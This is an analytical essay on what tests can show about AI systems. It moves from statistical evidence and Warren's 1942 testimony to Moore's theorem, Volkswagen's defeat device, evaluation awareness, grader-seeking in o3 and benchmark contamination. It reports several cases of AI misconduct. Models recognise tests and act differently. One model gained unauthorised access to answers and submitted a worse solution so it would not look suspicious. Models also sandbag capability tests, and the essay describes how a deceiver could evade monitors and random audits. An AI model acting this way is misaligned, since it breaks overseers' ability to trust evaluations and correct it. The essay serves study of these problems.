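The philosopher of statistics Deborah Mayo assesses evidence without assigning prior probabilities to hypotheses. In *Statistical Inference as Severe Testing* (2018), she argues that a result supports a claim only if the claim has passed a severe test, meaning one that would very probably have exposed the error if the claim were false. A result that was almost certain to occur whether or not the claim was true therefore doesn't support it.

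By this standard, the test on short stories is a severe test of whether the system can answer such questions, because 98% of incapable systems would have failed it. But it is a very poor test of whether a system that can answer them also understands them, because hollow systems and systems that understand would have failed it at the same rate, only 5%.

A Bayesian could reply that most systems without understanding are incapable, so the test would have caught 91% of systems that don't understand. The arithmetic is right, but the figure depends on how many hollow systems the tester assumed at the start. Mayo wants testers to ask, for each particular way a claim could be wrong, whether the test would have caught it.

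Her requirement keeps us from treating a claim as tested just because a pass made it more probable. Suppose someone claims that the system can answer the questions and also enjoys answering them. A pass raises the probability of this combined claim, because it excludes most of the cases in which the system can't answer, but the tester hasn't tested for enjoyment. The rise in the probability of "understands" from 35% to 85% is similar. The test supports only the part about answering questions, and the rest comes from the 7 to 1 odds that the tester assumed beforehand.

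Mayo's approach and Bayes' rule serve slightly different purposes. A tester deciding whether to rely on a system needs an overall estimate, which severity alone doesn't give her. If she publishes the result, she should say which errors her test would have caught, since her readers may have different priors.

### The most ominous sign

On 21 February 1942, about eleven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, California's attorney general, Earl Warren, testified before a congressional committee in San Francisco. There had been no known sabotage by Japanese Americans, and many people took this to mean that none was planned. In *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California*, Warren called the absence of sabotage "the most ominous sign in our whole situation". He argued that saboteurs were waiting for a set date, because scattered attacks would have alerted the authorities.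 He agreed when the chairman suggested that they would be fools to reveal their plans now.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, uses this testimony as an example of bad reasoning in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* (Read the Sequences). A fifth column, a secret group working for the enemy, might well delay its sabotage. But an absence of sabotage is even more likely if there is no fifth column, so it has to lower the probability that one exists, even if only slightly.

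The probability before a test must equal the average of the probabilities after each possible result, weighted by how likely each result is. If one result would raise it, the other must lower it. In the short stories example, a pass raises the probability that the system is hollow from 5% to 12%, and a failure lowers it to 0.4%. Passes happen 39% of the time and failures 61%, so the weighted average is 5%. Someone who counts a pass as evidence of skilled deception must therefore count a failure as evidence against deception. If either result would have made him more suspicious, he should have been more suspicious before the test, or else he has made a mistake.

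A more defensible version of Warren's argument separates patient saboteurs from careless ones. Suppose the starting probabilities are 80% for no fifth column, 10% for a careless one and 10% for a patient one. Suppose also that a careless group would have had a 90% chance of striking by now, while a patient one would still be waiting. After weeks without sabotage, the probability of a patient fifth column rises from 10% to 11%, so Warren could consistently have become a little more worried about that. But the probability of any fifth column falls from 20% to 12%.

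A contributor to *Seq Rerun Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence*, an online discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, points out that the absence of sabotage doesn't change the odds between no fifth column and a secretive one. In these invented figures, the odds stay at 8 to 1 against a secretive one. A passed test likewise doesn't change the odds between a system that understands and a hollow one, so the decision again depends on the priors.

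Warren based his high prior on the Axis powers' methods in other countries and on maps of Japanese-owned land near military sites. Intelligence sources had better information and were much less worried. According to the National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, each of President Roosevelt's main sources saw only a very limited risk, and none recommended removing everyone of Japanese ancestry. K. D. Ringle of naval intelligence estimated that about 3% might act as saboteurs or spies, and he thought the authorities could identify them individually.

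Warren treated another silence as suspicious. He asked roughly forty district attorneys and forty sheriffs whether any Japanese resident had ever told them about disloyal activity, and all of them said no. He found this "almost unbelievable". But by his own account, local officers had instructions to leave such investigations to the FBI. The National Park Service reports that Ringle had an effective network of Japanese American informants, which he shared with the FBI. Loyal residents were giving information to people Warren hadn't asked, so the answers he got were weak evidence of disloyalty at best.

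Two days before Warren spoke, the president had signed the order that allowed the removals. The government excluded and detained 120,000 people without reviewing their cases individually. According to the National Park Service, no American citizen of Japanese ancestry committed a documented act of espionage, sabotage or fifth column activity. But Warren's reasoning would have been wrong even if someone had later committed sabotage.

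### When a clean record stops counting

Some people who worry about deceptive AI claim that once a system is skilled enough at deceiving, its good behaviour gives us almost no evidence about its aims. This claim avoids Warren's mistake of treating good behaviour as evidence of deception.

Suppose an honest system passes 99% of tests. How much we learn from a pass then depends on how often a deceptive system would pass too. For the last column of the table, we assume that the ten tests are independent.

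| How often a deceiver looks clean | Likelihood ratio for honesty, one clean test | After ten clean tests |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9.9 | about 9 billion |
| 60% | 1.65 | about 150 |
| 95% | 1.04 | about 1.5 |
| 99% | 1 | 1 |

Ten clean results almost rule out a clumsy deceiver and are quite strong evidence against a moderately good one, but they barely count against one that slips up only 5% of the time. If the deceiver never slips up, as in the last row, the tester should believe exactly what she believed before the tests. If she thought the system was probably honest, she should still think so, because doubts about the results give her no new reason to accuse it.

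A passed test is hard to interpret when the signs of deceptive skill disappear. For example, an AI company might test models of increasing size for the skills they would need to hide their aims, such as recognising that they are in training or manipulating the people who give them feedback. If the scores rise with size at first but fall for the largest models, those models may be worse at these skills, or they may have become good enough to hide what they can do.

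Larger models are generally more capable, and researchers who looked for exceptions found few. The company should therefore be suspicious if the scores fall. But larger models also understand better what people want, so some problems with their aims could conceivably become easier to fix.

Rising scores would be worrying too, but this reasoning differs from Warren's argument as long as some result would be reassuring. Low scores at every size would be reassuring, because if large models were hiding their skills, a somewhat smaller model should have had the skills without being able to hide them completely, and it would have scored higher. This inference fails if the ability to hide appears suddenly between one size and the next.

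The company could also damage a large model slightly, for example by adding random noise to its workings, and test it again. Damage shouldn't make a model more skilled, so a higher score would suggest that the undamaged model had been holding back. But a model that was good enough at deception might expect the company to be suspicious of falling scores, and let its scores level off instead.

A company would do better to decide in advance how skilled at deception a model can be before behavioural tests of it stop being trustworthy. It could use small models that plainly can't deceive it as a baseline. It could treat a clean record as ordinary evidence for models below the limit, but it would need another kind of evidence, perhaps from inside the model, for those above it. Setting the limit is hard because a model already above it may deliberately do badly on the tests of deceptive skill.

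## Can tests catch a system that behaves well only when tested?

In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore proved that no finite experiment can fully identify an unknown machine. The machines in his proof have a finite number of internal states. At each step, a machine takes an input, gives an output and moves to another state according to fixed rules. For any such machine and any experiment on it, other machines would have given the same results, even though a further experiment could tell them apart.

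*Bell's Theorem from Moore's Theorem* (Fields, 2012) explains that an experimenter's results can show that a machine has at least a certain number of states, but can't rule out more. The rules she writes down may fit everything she has seen and still be only some of the rules of a larger machine, with states she hasn't reached yet. Fields doesn't see this as a reason to give up on experiments, because the experimenter can still adopt the hypothesis that she has found all the states and keep testing it.

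### A machine that waits

Suppose a machine has a single button and shows 0 or 1 each time someone presses it. A constant machine always shows 0 and needs only one state. A delayed machine shows 0 for the first n presses and 1 after that. It needs n + 1 states, because it has to keep count. For n = 3, its rules are:

| State | Shows when pressed | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 |
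| 3 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |

After three presses, both machines have shown 0, 0, 0. A fourth press distinguishes them, but it wouldn't expose a delayed machine with five states. Whenever the tester stops, a delayed machine with one more state could still change its output on the next press.

If she knows that the machine has at most m states, though, m presses are enough to tell whether it will ever show a 1. By then, the machine has either been through all of its states or returned to an earlier one and started repeating. If it has shown only 0 so far, it will show 0 forever. One press fewer isn't enough, because a delayed machine with m states shows its first 1 on press m.

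The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Automata, experiments with* gives a more general result for machines with any number of buttons. If a machine has r states and no two are equivalent, then for any two states, some sequence of at most r − 1 inputs will tell them apart. But a tester has to know the machine to choose the right sequence. If she doesn't know how many states there are, no algorithm can identify every machine, although many can still be identified.

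A limit on the number of states rarely helps, even if an engineer can find it, because a small memory can have a huge number of states. A 64-bit counter takes up only eight bytes but has 2⁶⁴ states, so it can wait about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ steps before the system's behaviour changes. A tester pressing the button a billion times a second would need about 585 years to reach that point.

The arithmetic that ruled out a complete table of stored answers makes testing harder here, because each extra bit of storage in a counter doubles the number of presses the tester needs. A delayed change in behaviour therefore needs little storage.

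Engineers who test software against a specification have the same problem. Vaandrager and Melse (2024) point out in *New Fault Domains for Conformance Testing of Finite State Machines* that each additional yes-or-no variable in a program can double its number of states. Known methods are guaranteed to catch every fault in a program with up to m states, but the number of tests they need grows exponentially with the difference between m and the number of states in the specification.

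Vaandrager and Melse suggest assuming instead that any faulty extra state is only a few inputs away from a state the tester knows how to reach. For a turnstile, the known states are locked and unlocked, and the inputs are coins and pushes. Two standard testing methods are then guaranteed to find every such fault, even if there are a great many extra states. The assumption seems reasonable for ordinary programming mistakes, but it would be a poor one for a machine designed to wait before misbehaving.

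Testing is even harder when a machine has more buttons. Moore also described machines that work like combination locks. A keypad that behaves normally until someone enters one particular 20-digit code needs only about 21 states, but a tester who doesn't know the code has 10²⁰ possibilities to try. At a billion codes a second, trying them all would take more than 3,000 years.

A counter is a rather clumsy way to cheat on tests, because it runs out after a fixed number of steps whether or not the testing is over. A machine that could recognise a test would not need a waiting time set in advance.

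### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose emission controls worked fully only during tests. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, with the car's driving wheels on rollers and a driver following a published pattern of speeds. According to a September 2015 notice from the US Environmental Protection Agency, software in the cars detected these tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. It then turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

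Repeating the laboratory test would never have exposed Volkswagen's test-detecting software. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University used portable instruments to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads, and they published the results in 2014. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and another 5 to 20 times, although both models had passed in the laboratory. Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled the cars, but California's regulator retested them and found that emissions on the road were still high. The company admitted using the software in September 2015.

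Road measurements worked partly because the cars exceeded the limit on almost every journey, so a few ordinary trips were enough. It was also safe to let the cars behave as they did outside tests.

The online essay *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure* describes two problems with testing AI systems, and road measurements would help with only one of them. It names the first after Lance Armstrong, who won the Tour de France seven times and seemed unusually clean until an investigation found he had used drugs throughout his career. If developers change how they train an AI system and then catch it deceiving people less often, the system may have become more honest, better at deceiving, or better at judging when it would get caught.

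The other problem is named after King Lear, who gave his kingdom to two daughters who flattered him while he ruled and turned on him afterwards. Similarly, a system might behave well only while people can shut it down or retrain it. They could find out what it would do with real power only by giving it that power, and by then it would be too late to act on the result.

According to the essay, a system that deceives people only when it won't be caught could still be useful if people audit it widely enough. Suppose testers check a random 1% of tasks, and the system can't tell which. If it misbehaves in 300 tasks, the chance that none of them is checked is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If it misbehaves only once, the chance is 99%. Random checks are therefore likely to catch a system that cheats routinely, as Volkswagen's cars did, but unlikely to catch one that waits for a single opportunity.

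### What a finite test can identify

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, turns the problem into a theorem about AI systems. An evaluation regime, E, is a testing procedure, such as a benchmark or a set of adversarial questions. It can produce only a finite set of exchanges between the tester and the system, called H_E. A hypothesis, θ, describes how the system would behave in every possible exchange, whether or not it is part of a test. It does this by giving the probability of each response:

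π_θ(a | h, z)

Here a is the response, h is the exchange so far, and z is any clue the system has about whether it is being tested. Two hypotheses are observationally equivalent under E if each possible test record is as likely under one hypothesis as under the other.

The theorem makes three assumptions:

1. The tester sees only exchanges in H_E.
2. The hypotheses under consideration include some on which responses depend on the clue z.
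3. Two different hypotheses agree on everything in H_E but disagree about some exchanges outside it.

No test using E can therefore establish which of those two hypotheses is true. To prove this, Santos-Grueiro calculates the probability of a whole test record. That probability depends on how likely the tester is to ask each question, how likely the system is to give each reply, and how likely each clue is during a test. All of these are the same under both hypotheses, so every possible record, and any score calculated from the records, is equally likely under both.

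The proof is correct, but its third assumption is nearly the same as its conclusion. If two hypotheses predict the same behaviour throughout the test, the test can't separate them. The theorem doesn't need the clue, since the delayed machine matches the constant one for n presses without detecting that it is being tested. The clue matters in practice because it gives a system an easy way to satisfy the third assumption.

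The theorem implies that for every finite test, there could be some deceiver that passes it, but it doesn't follow that one deceiver could pass every test. Volkswagen's software let its cars pass the laboratory test, but they failed on the road. Some other car could also pass a test that added road measurements, but it might be much harder to build.

Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulation in which an agent crosses a grid containing lava. During tests, blue guardrails always surround a bridge, but in use they appear only half the time. One agent always avoids the lava, and another takes a risky shortcut when it finds few guardrails. Each agent made 100,000 simulated trips under each set of conditions.

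| | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 9 | 24 |
| Takes shortcuts without guardrails | 8 | 48,381 |

The worse agent had one fewer failure in the tests, a difference too small to be meaningful. Santos-Grueiro also made a small language model that behaved differently depending on whether its instructions included an announcement of a test, but the difference disappeared when the announcement was reworded.

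One could object that two-faced behaviour is more complicated than plain good behaviour, so training should rarely produce it. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary training methods produced it easily in the small model. But that model had been trained to behave in two ways, so the result shows that such behaviour is possible but is only weak evidence of how often it would arise when nobody wanted it. A tester still needs a rough estimate of that frequency to set her prior odds.

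Santos-Grueiro says tests are still useful despite the theorem, because they find failures and filter out incompetent systems. The theorem doesn't imply that a well-behaved system is deceiving anyone. Benchmarks can measure behaviour accurately under their own conditions, but their results don't establish how a system behaves everywhere. The theorem might not apply to systems too simple to take account of their context.

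The same paper gives a limit on how differently a system can behave in tests and in use, assuming that both are equally likely:

V ≤ √(2I)

V is the largest difference between tests and use in the probability of any kind of response. I is how much information, in nats, all the system's observations together carry about whether it is in a test. (A fair coin toss carries about 0.69 nats.) If I is 0.02, no response can be more than 20 percentage points more common in use than in tests. To lower that limit to two points, testers would have to reduce I to 0.0002.

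Testers could make good behaviour in tests more trustworthy by making tests look more like ordinary use. But the system can also observe the situation it is in. If a chance to seize power comes up only in use, the system can tell from that chance that it isn't being tested, however the tests are worded.

*When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) argues that harder and more varied tests don't solve the problem as long as the system can recognise them. Weak clues can also add up. If each of 25 independent messages is only 1.2 times as likely in a test as in real use, all 25 together are about 95 times as likely in a test.

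In the same follow-up, Santos-Grueiro tried training models to rely less on such clues. In three artificial cases, this reduced the bad behaviour without measurably reducing the models' usefulness. But the results varied between models, and stronger training sometimes brought the behaviour back.

### How well language models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a system's ability to recognise that it is being tested, whether or not it acts on that knowledge. Researchers often measure it by showing a language model transcripts of tests and of real conversations and asking which are which. They usually report the AUROC, which is the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

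In 2025, Joe Needham and colleagues tried this with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts. The best score was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 for transcripts in which an AI system was working as an agent. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports those figures and repeats the exercise with 12 newer models, 746 transcripts and better-chosen questions. Scores ranged from 0.76, for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5, to 0.89, for Claude Opus 4.6. Each company's newest model scored higher than its older ones. Google's scores rose from 0.76 to 0.87, for example, and OpenAI's from 0.78 to 0.83.

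The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 may not mean much. The trend within companies is better evidence that recognition is improving. Companies have since released several stronger models, which may well score higher.

A model with an AUROC of 0.89 could still behave very differently in tests and in use. The definition of AUROC implies that such a model could pick a cut-off at which it flagged tests at least 53 percentage points more often than real conversations. If it behaved well only in the conversations it flagged, its rate of good behaviour could differ by that much between tests and use.

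But the models also mistook many real conversations for tests. In one comparison using real coding sessions, they answered "test" 41% of the time on average when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the replies, and about 60% when a Gemini model had. A system that wanted above all to avoid being caught would therefore have reason to behave well in much of its real work too.

Li and colleagues found that the measurements depend on details that have little to do with the models being measured. Which model had written the replies in a real conversation explained about 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversation seemed. Asking every model the same questions, instead of the ones that worked best for each, lowered some scores by up to 0.08, more than the gap between many of the models.

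A model that wanted to hide its evaluation awareness could deliberately give wrong answers when tested for it. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit on how well a model recognises tests without being asked, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked probably won't do so on its own. This reasoning assumes that the model answers honestly, which they say nobody has checked.

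*Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) examined the reasons fairly small models gave for thinking they were in a test. The smallest relied heavily on a few telltale phrases. As models approached 12 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), they more often reasoned about the situation as a whole or remembered the benchmark. Testers can delete a telltale phrase much more easily than they can make an invented situation believable in every respect.

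To get round this, Marcus Williams and colleagues at OpenAI proposed in 2025 that testers take a real conversation, remove the last reply and have the model under test write a new one. This is probably the closest equivalent to testing a Volkswagen on the road. But Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model's style survived even when they replaced the last nine messages, and still affected whether the conversation looked like a test. The method also can't cover situations that haven't happened yet.

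### Recognising a test and acting on it

High scores for evaluation awareness don't show that a model behaves differently when it is being tested. An office worker who recognises a fire drill may still leave by the stairs as she would in a real fire. Li and colleagues measured only how well models recognise tests, because methods for measuring whether they act differently as a result are still at an early stage.

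Models' written reasoning gives some evidence of whether they recognise tests. Li and colleagues cite an Apollo Research finding that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned being tested in up to a third of runs in tests for scheming. They also cite Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the report a company publishes about a new model), in which such remarks rose from 20% to 80% during training. But a model can mention a test without changing its behaviour, or recognise one without mentioning it. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned tests less than 1% of the time, but that hardly shows they failed to notice them.

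*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) separates what a model represents internally about being tested from what it says or does about it. All six models in the study had an internal signal that distinguished tests from real use. In several other studies that Li and colleagues list, including Anthropic's, changing such signals changed how safely a model behaved, so at least some models behave differently when they recognise a test.

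Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos describes a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to a task. The model then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Siding with the grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to measure whether a model acts on its beliefs about an examiner. Developers train many models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's outputs and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. A model trained this way could learn to do what its developers want, or to do whatever it thinks the grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, the two kinds of model behave identically, so no ordinary test can tell them apart.

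The researchers tested whether a model cares what its grader rewards by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task and company leaders who preferred honesty, while the other described the reverse. Both copies then did the same task. If a model doesn't care what the grader rewards, the two copies should behave much the same, apart from any influence of the leaders' preferences.

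They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a training run without safety training. In one task, the model had promised its supervisor that it would be honest and could finish the task only by breaking that promise.

| | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
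| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78, so the late version's honesty depended far more than the earlier version's on what the grader seemed to want. But a tester who saw only the 9% would think the late version was more honest.

The model did not seem to be following company leaders' preferences, which also differed between the two sets of documents, because it moved in the opposite direction from what the leaders wanted. The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to use double quotation marks. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later versions of the model sided more with the grader against users or developers. When the conflict in the documents was between other parties, with no grader involved, the results changed much less during training.

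These versions of o3 had no safety training, so we can't infer from the 87% how often a released model would break a promise. The results also varied between tasks and trended upward on only some of them. But they show that training for ability alone can produce a model whose good behaviour depends on what it expects an examiner to reward.

Højmark and colleagues trained the beliefs into the model because a capable model might otherwise see through the experiment. Some models did when the researchers stated the grader's preference openly. GPT-5.5 took the conflict between grader and user to be a test and wrote its code the way the user wanted. Another model said it should side with users because graders would reward that. A tester who looked only at the final answers would have counted both as successes.

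The method gets around Santos-Grueiro's theorem because the researchers alter copies of the system and compare them, rather than testing a fixed system from the outside. Someone with access only to the finished product usually can't do this. The method also depends on the model believing the documents, and on the extra training not changing it in other ways. The training did have some side effects. Early on, both sets of documents made the model break its promise much less often than before, perhaps because they discussed honesty so much.

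### Behaving worse in a test

Li and colleagues note that recognising a test can also make a model behave worse, because it may detect that its actions in a simulation will have no consequences. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, turned the emission controls fully on when it detected a test.

A tester who sees a model attack a simulated company therefore can't be sure that it would attack a real one. But it isn't very reassuring that the model recognised the simulation, because the same model might one day mistake a real company's computers for a simulation.

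Making tests more realistic could have a drawback. A model that has seen many convincing simulations in training may learn that convincing details are no reason to think a situation is real. Testers would then get more natural behaviour in their tests, but the model might also become more likely to mistake a real situation for a test.

### Deciding whether a model is safe to use

AI companies still have to decide whether their models are safe enough to use. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. Højmark and colleagues' results make this worry reasonable.

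Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) relies on more than test results and assesses two kinds of hidden misalignment separately. It considers severe misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere very unlikely, based partly on experience with earlier models and partly on alignment tests. For misalignment that appears only in some contexts, it makes the weaker claim that the expected harm is low, and adds that monitoring and other safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe. It lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than Anthropic believes.

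METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this argument in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. They could therefore examine the company's reasoning, but they ran no new tests of the models. Anthropic could veto publication or remove passages. METR says that Anthropic removed nothing and that its own conclusions didn't change during the process.

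A company could avoid the problem of hidden aims by showing that a model can't do serious harm, whatever its aims. But a model may deliberately do badly on the tests of ability used to show this. Anthropic's report begins its case with the claim that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, and lists the possibility that this is wrong as another limitation. Even if the claim is right, it applies only to particular models. The next model could get the same results on every alignment test and be capable of much more harm.

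## What do benchmark scores show about understanding in current AI systems?

AI companies usually announce a new model by publishing its scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. HumanEval, for example, has 164 short programming problems, so a score of 90% means the model solved about 148 of them. People want to know whether the model can program in general, not just whether it can solve those problems, and some also want to know whether it understands what it is doing.

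Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property it is meant to measure. A bathroom scale has high construct validity as a test of weight but much lower construct validity as a test of health. In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 articles from leading conferences to see how carefully researchers establish the construct validity of language model benchmarks. They tested no models. They warn that a benchmark with only a weak connection to the ability in its title can lead to poorly supported scientific claims and misdirected research, and they published a checklist for building new benchmarks.

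A review like this can't show how much a particular model's score overstates its ability. That requires finding out how the model got the score.

### Higher scores without more ability

Contamination is the presence of benchmark questions or answers in a model's training data. It can happen even if nobody means to cheat, because developers train language models on a large part of the public internet, where many benchmarks are posted with their answers.

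*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) gives unusually direct evidence that some models have seen benchmark questions in training. The researchers studied four base models, which developers have trained to continue text but not yet to act as assistants. They gave each model a few solved examples and one benchmark question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models wrote out other questions from the same test, with the correct answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced four HumanEval problems in a row, along with a misspelling ("examble") from the original.

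A question counted as leaked only if the model reproduced all of it together with the reference answer. ERNIE reproduced 96% of HumanEval in this way, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, from another Chinese company, reproduced 9%. Marking each model's leaked questions wrong lowered ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks from 85.2 to 68.6 and moved it from first to last among the four models.

The leak is certain, but the new scores probably exaggerate its effect, because they penalise a model for having seen a question even if it could have solved it anyway. The last column of this table shows how ERNIE did on the questions it didn't recite, calculated from the published figures.

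| Benchmark | Share recited | Ordinary score | Score with recited questions marked wrong | Score on the other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 96.3% | 100% | 3.7% | 100% |
| OpenBookQA (science) | 85.4% | 98.6% | 14.2% | about 97% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 80.1% | 91.2% | 17.2% | about 86% |

ERNIE did nearly as well on the questions it hadn't recited. It may have been able to solve most of the benchmark without having seen the questions, or it may have seen those questions too but not recited them. We can't tell which from these figures.

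*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measured the effect more directly, by contaminating a model on purpose. One copy of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, was trained on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus six whole benchmarks, each repeated three times. The contaminated copy averaged 53.3% on those benchmarks and the clean copy 42.5%. On problems from a 2025 mathematics competition, contamination raised the score from 21.7% to 40%, so the model still failed most of the problems after seeing each of them three times. A third copy, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, scored higher than the contaminated copy, averaging 61.2%, but needed nearly ninety times as many examples.

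Outsiders usually can't search a model's training data for test questions, because most leading developers don't release it. Developers can search it themselves and delete any copies they find. But *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) points out that paraphrases, fragments of solutions and online discussions of the questions may remain and can still lead a model to the right answer.

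A score can also rise because the questions give away their answers. If the correct option in a multiple-choice test is usually the longest, a model can do well without reading the questions. *BenchMarker* (2026) borrows from education research to look for such shortcuts. It uses language models to screen multiple-choice questions for them, as well as for contamination and bad writing. When its best version flagged a question as contaminated, human checkers agreed 86% of the time, but it missed many contaminated questions.

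Finally, developers can tune a model to a particular test without showing it the test questions. They might train it on thousands of similar problems or on the exact format the grader expects. Similarly, a student who works through ten years of past chemistry papers learns some chemistry and also learns what the examiner likes to ask, and her mark doesn't show how much is due to each.

A fixed public benchmark fails most of the conditions that allowed Shieber to rule out stored answers within a minute of conversation. The developer can know the questions beforehand, nobody follows up a weak reply, and readers see only the final score. Stored answers also need very little space. A thousand question-and-answer pairs of 2,000 characters each would take up about two megabytes.

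Benchmark makers can make their questions unpredictable again by keeping them secret. But a commenter on *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?* (2026), a discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, notes that secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to judge what the scores mean.

### Changing the questions

If a model has memorised a benchmark, small changes to the questions should lower its score. *Test of Time* (2025) reports that studies using paraphrases, expert edits and entirely new questions have consistently found lower scores on the altered versions.

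*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* compares two 2026 models on original and altered versions of 89 programming tasks. The originals come from a benchmark called DeepSWE. The altered versions come from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or the starting code and updates the tests that check the answers. An altered task might require lowercase filenames, for example. The models had four attempts at each original task and two at each altered one.

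| Model | Original tasks | Altered tasks |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% |

These large drops don't mean that the models had only memorised the tasks, since Kimi still solved 68% of them in a form it presumably hadn't seen before. Some of the drop might also have occurred because the changes made the tasks harder. Testing programmers who had seen neither version would show how much.

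Kimi's written reasoning is stronger evidence that it already knew what the tests check. Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark for AI agents, uses hidden tests to check their work. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of a Bach chorale, without giving ranges for the voices. When the researchers asked Kimi to list its instructions, it included all four ranges that the hidden tests check. Harmony textbooks also give ranges for the four voices, so this could have been a good guess. But Kimi stated apparent hidden rules while working on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. In an earlier audit of the same benchmark, researchers edited a task to contradict one of these rules, and the model kept following the old rule, which it can't have inferred from the edited task.

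Some models do no worse when the questions change. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) replaced all the names and concepts in a logic benchmark, changing "animal" to "angel", for example. Falcon3 10B, a small model, scored significantly lower on the new version. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google's leading model at the time, went from 89.7% to 99.3% with ordinary prompting and did at least as well as before with every other prompting method, so it wasn't relying on having seen the original words.

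Altering benchmark questions is a good way to detect a model that has memorised the answers, because its score should fall sharply. The method is less informative when a model's score falls by 15 points. Such a model plainly has some of the ability, but the original benchmark overstated how much.

### Potemkin understanding

An exam covers only a tiny part of what a student could do with a concept, yet most people trust exams. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, attribute this trust to the limited number of ways in which people misunderstand concepts. A student who thinks the middle line of a haiku has 8 syllables instead of 7 will get the definition wrong and make the same mistake in every haiku she writes, so an examiner can detect the misunderstanding with one well-chosen question.

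They state the idea mathematically. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels every relevant piece of text as valid or invalid. One function, f*, labels everything correctly. Let F be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a minimal set of questions, S, with this property:

if f is in F, and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

A person who answers the keystone questions correctly must have understood the concept, but this guarantee covers only the ways people interpret it. A language model might interpret the concept in a way no person would, answer every keystone question correctly and still get other questions about it wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

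The study used 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and psychological bias, such as the Shakespearean sonnet and the sunk cost fallacy. A correct definition served as the keystone. Seven models had to define each concept, identify instances of it, produce an example under certain constraints, and edit an example so that it did or didn't qualify. The models were Llama-3.3, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2-VL.

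The models defined concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. The table gives their error rates on the other tasks for concepts they had defined correctly.

| | Classifying examples | Producing examples | Editing examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 23% | 29% |
| GPT-4o | 27% | 38% | 35% |
| Qwen2-VL | 33% | 62% | 52% |
| All seven models | 28% | 40% | 40% |

The paper itself reports 55% for classification because it doubles the error rate so that 100% corresponds to guessing. An online critique, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that this makes the results look worse than they are. But the critique halves the figures for all three tasks, although the paper doubled only the classification figure, so the critique's error rates of 20% for producing and editing examples are too low.

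The critique's better objection is that the study had no human comparison. Many students memorise a definition but can't apply it. If a correct definition doesn't guarantee understanding in people, it isn't a keystone, and a model that fails after giving one may be failing as people do. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer this with an analysis in which they credited a model with passing the keystone only if it also classified several examples correctly. Success on further examples improved only modestly. They also give examples of mistakes that they think no person who understood the concept would make, but they didn't measure how often people make them.

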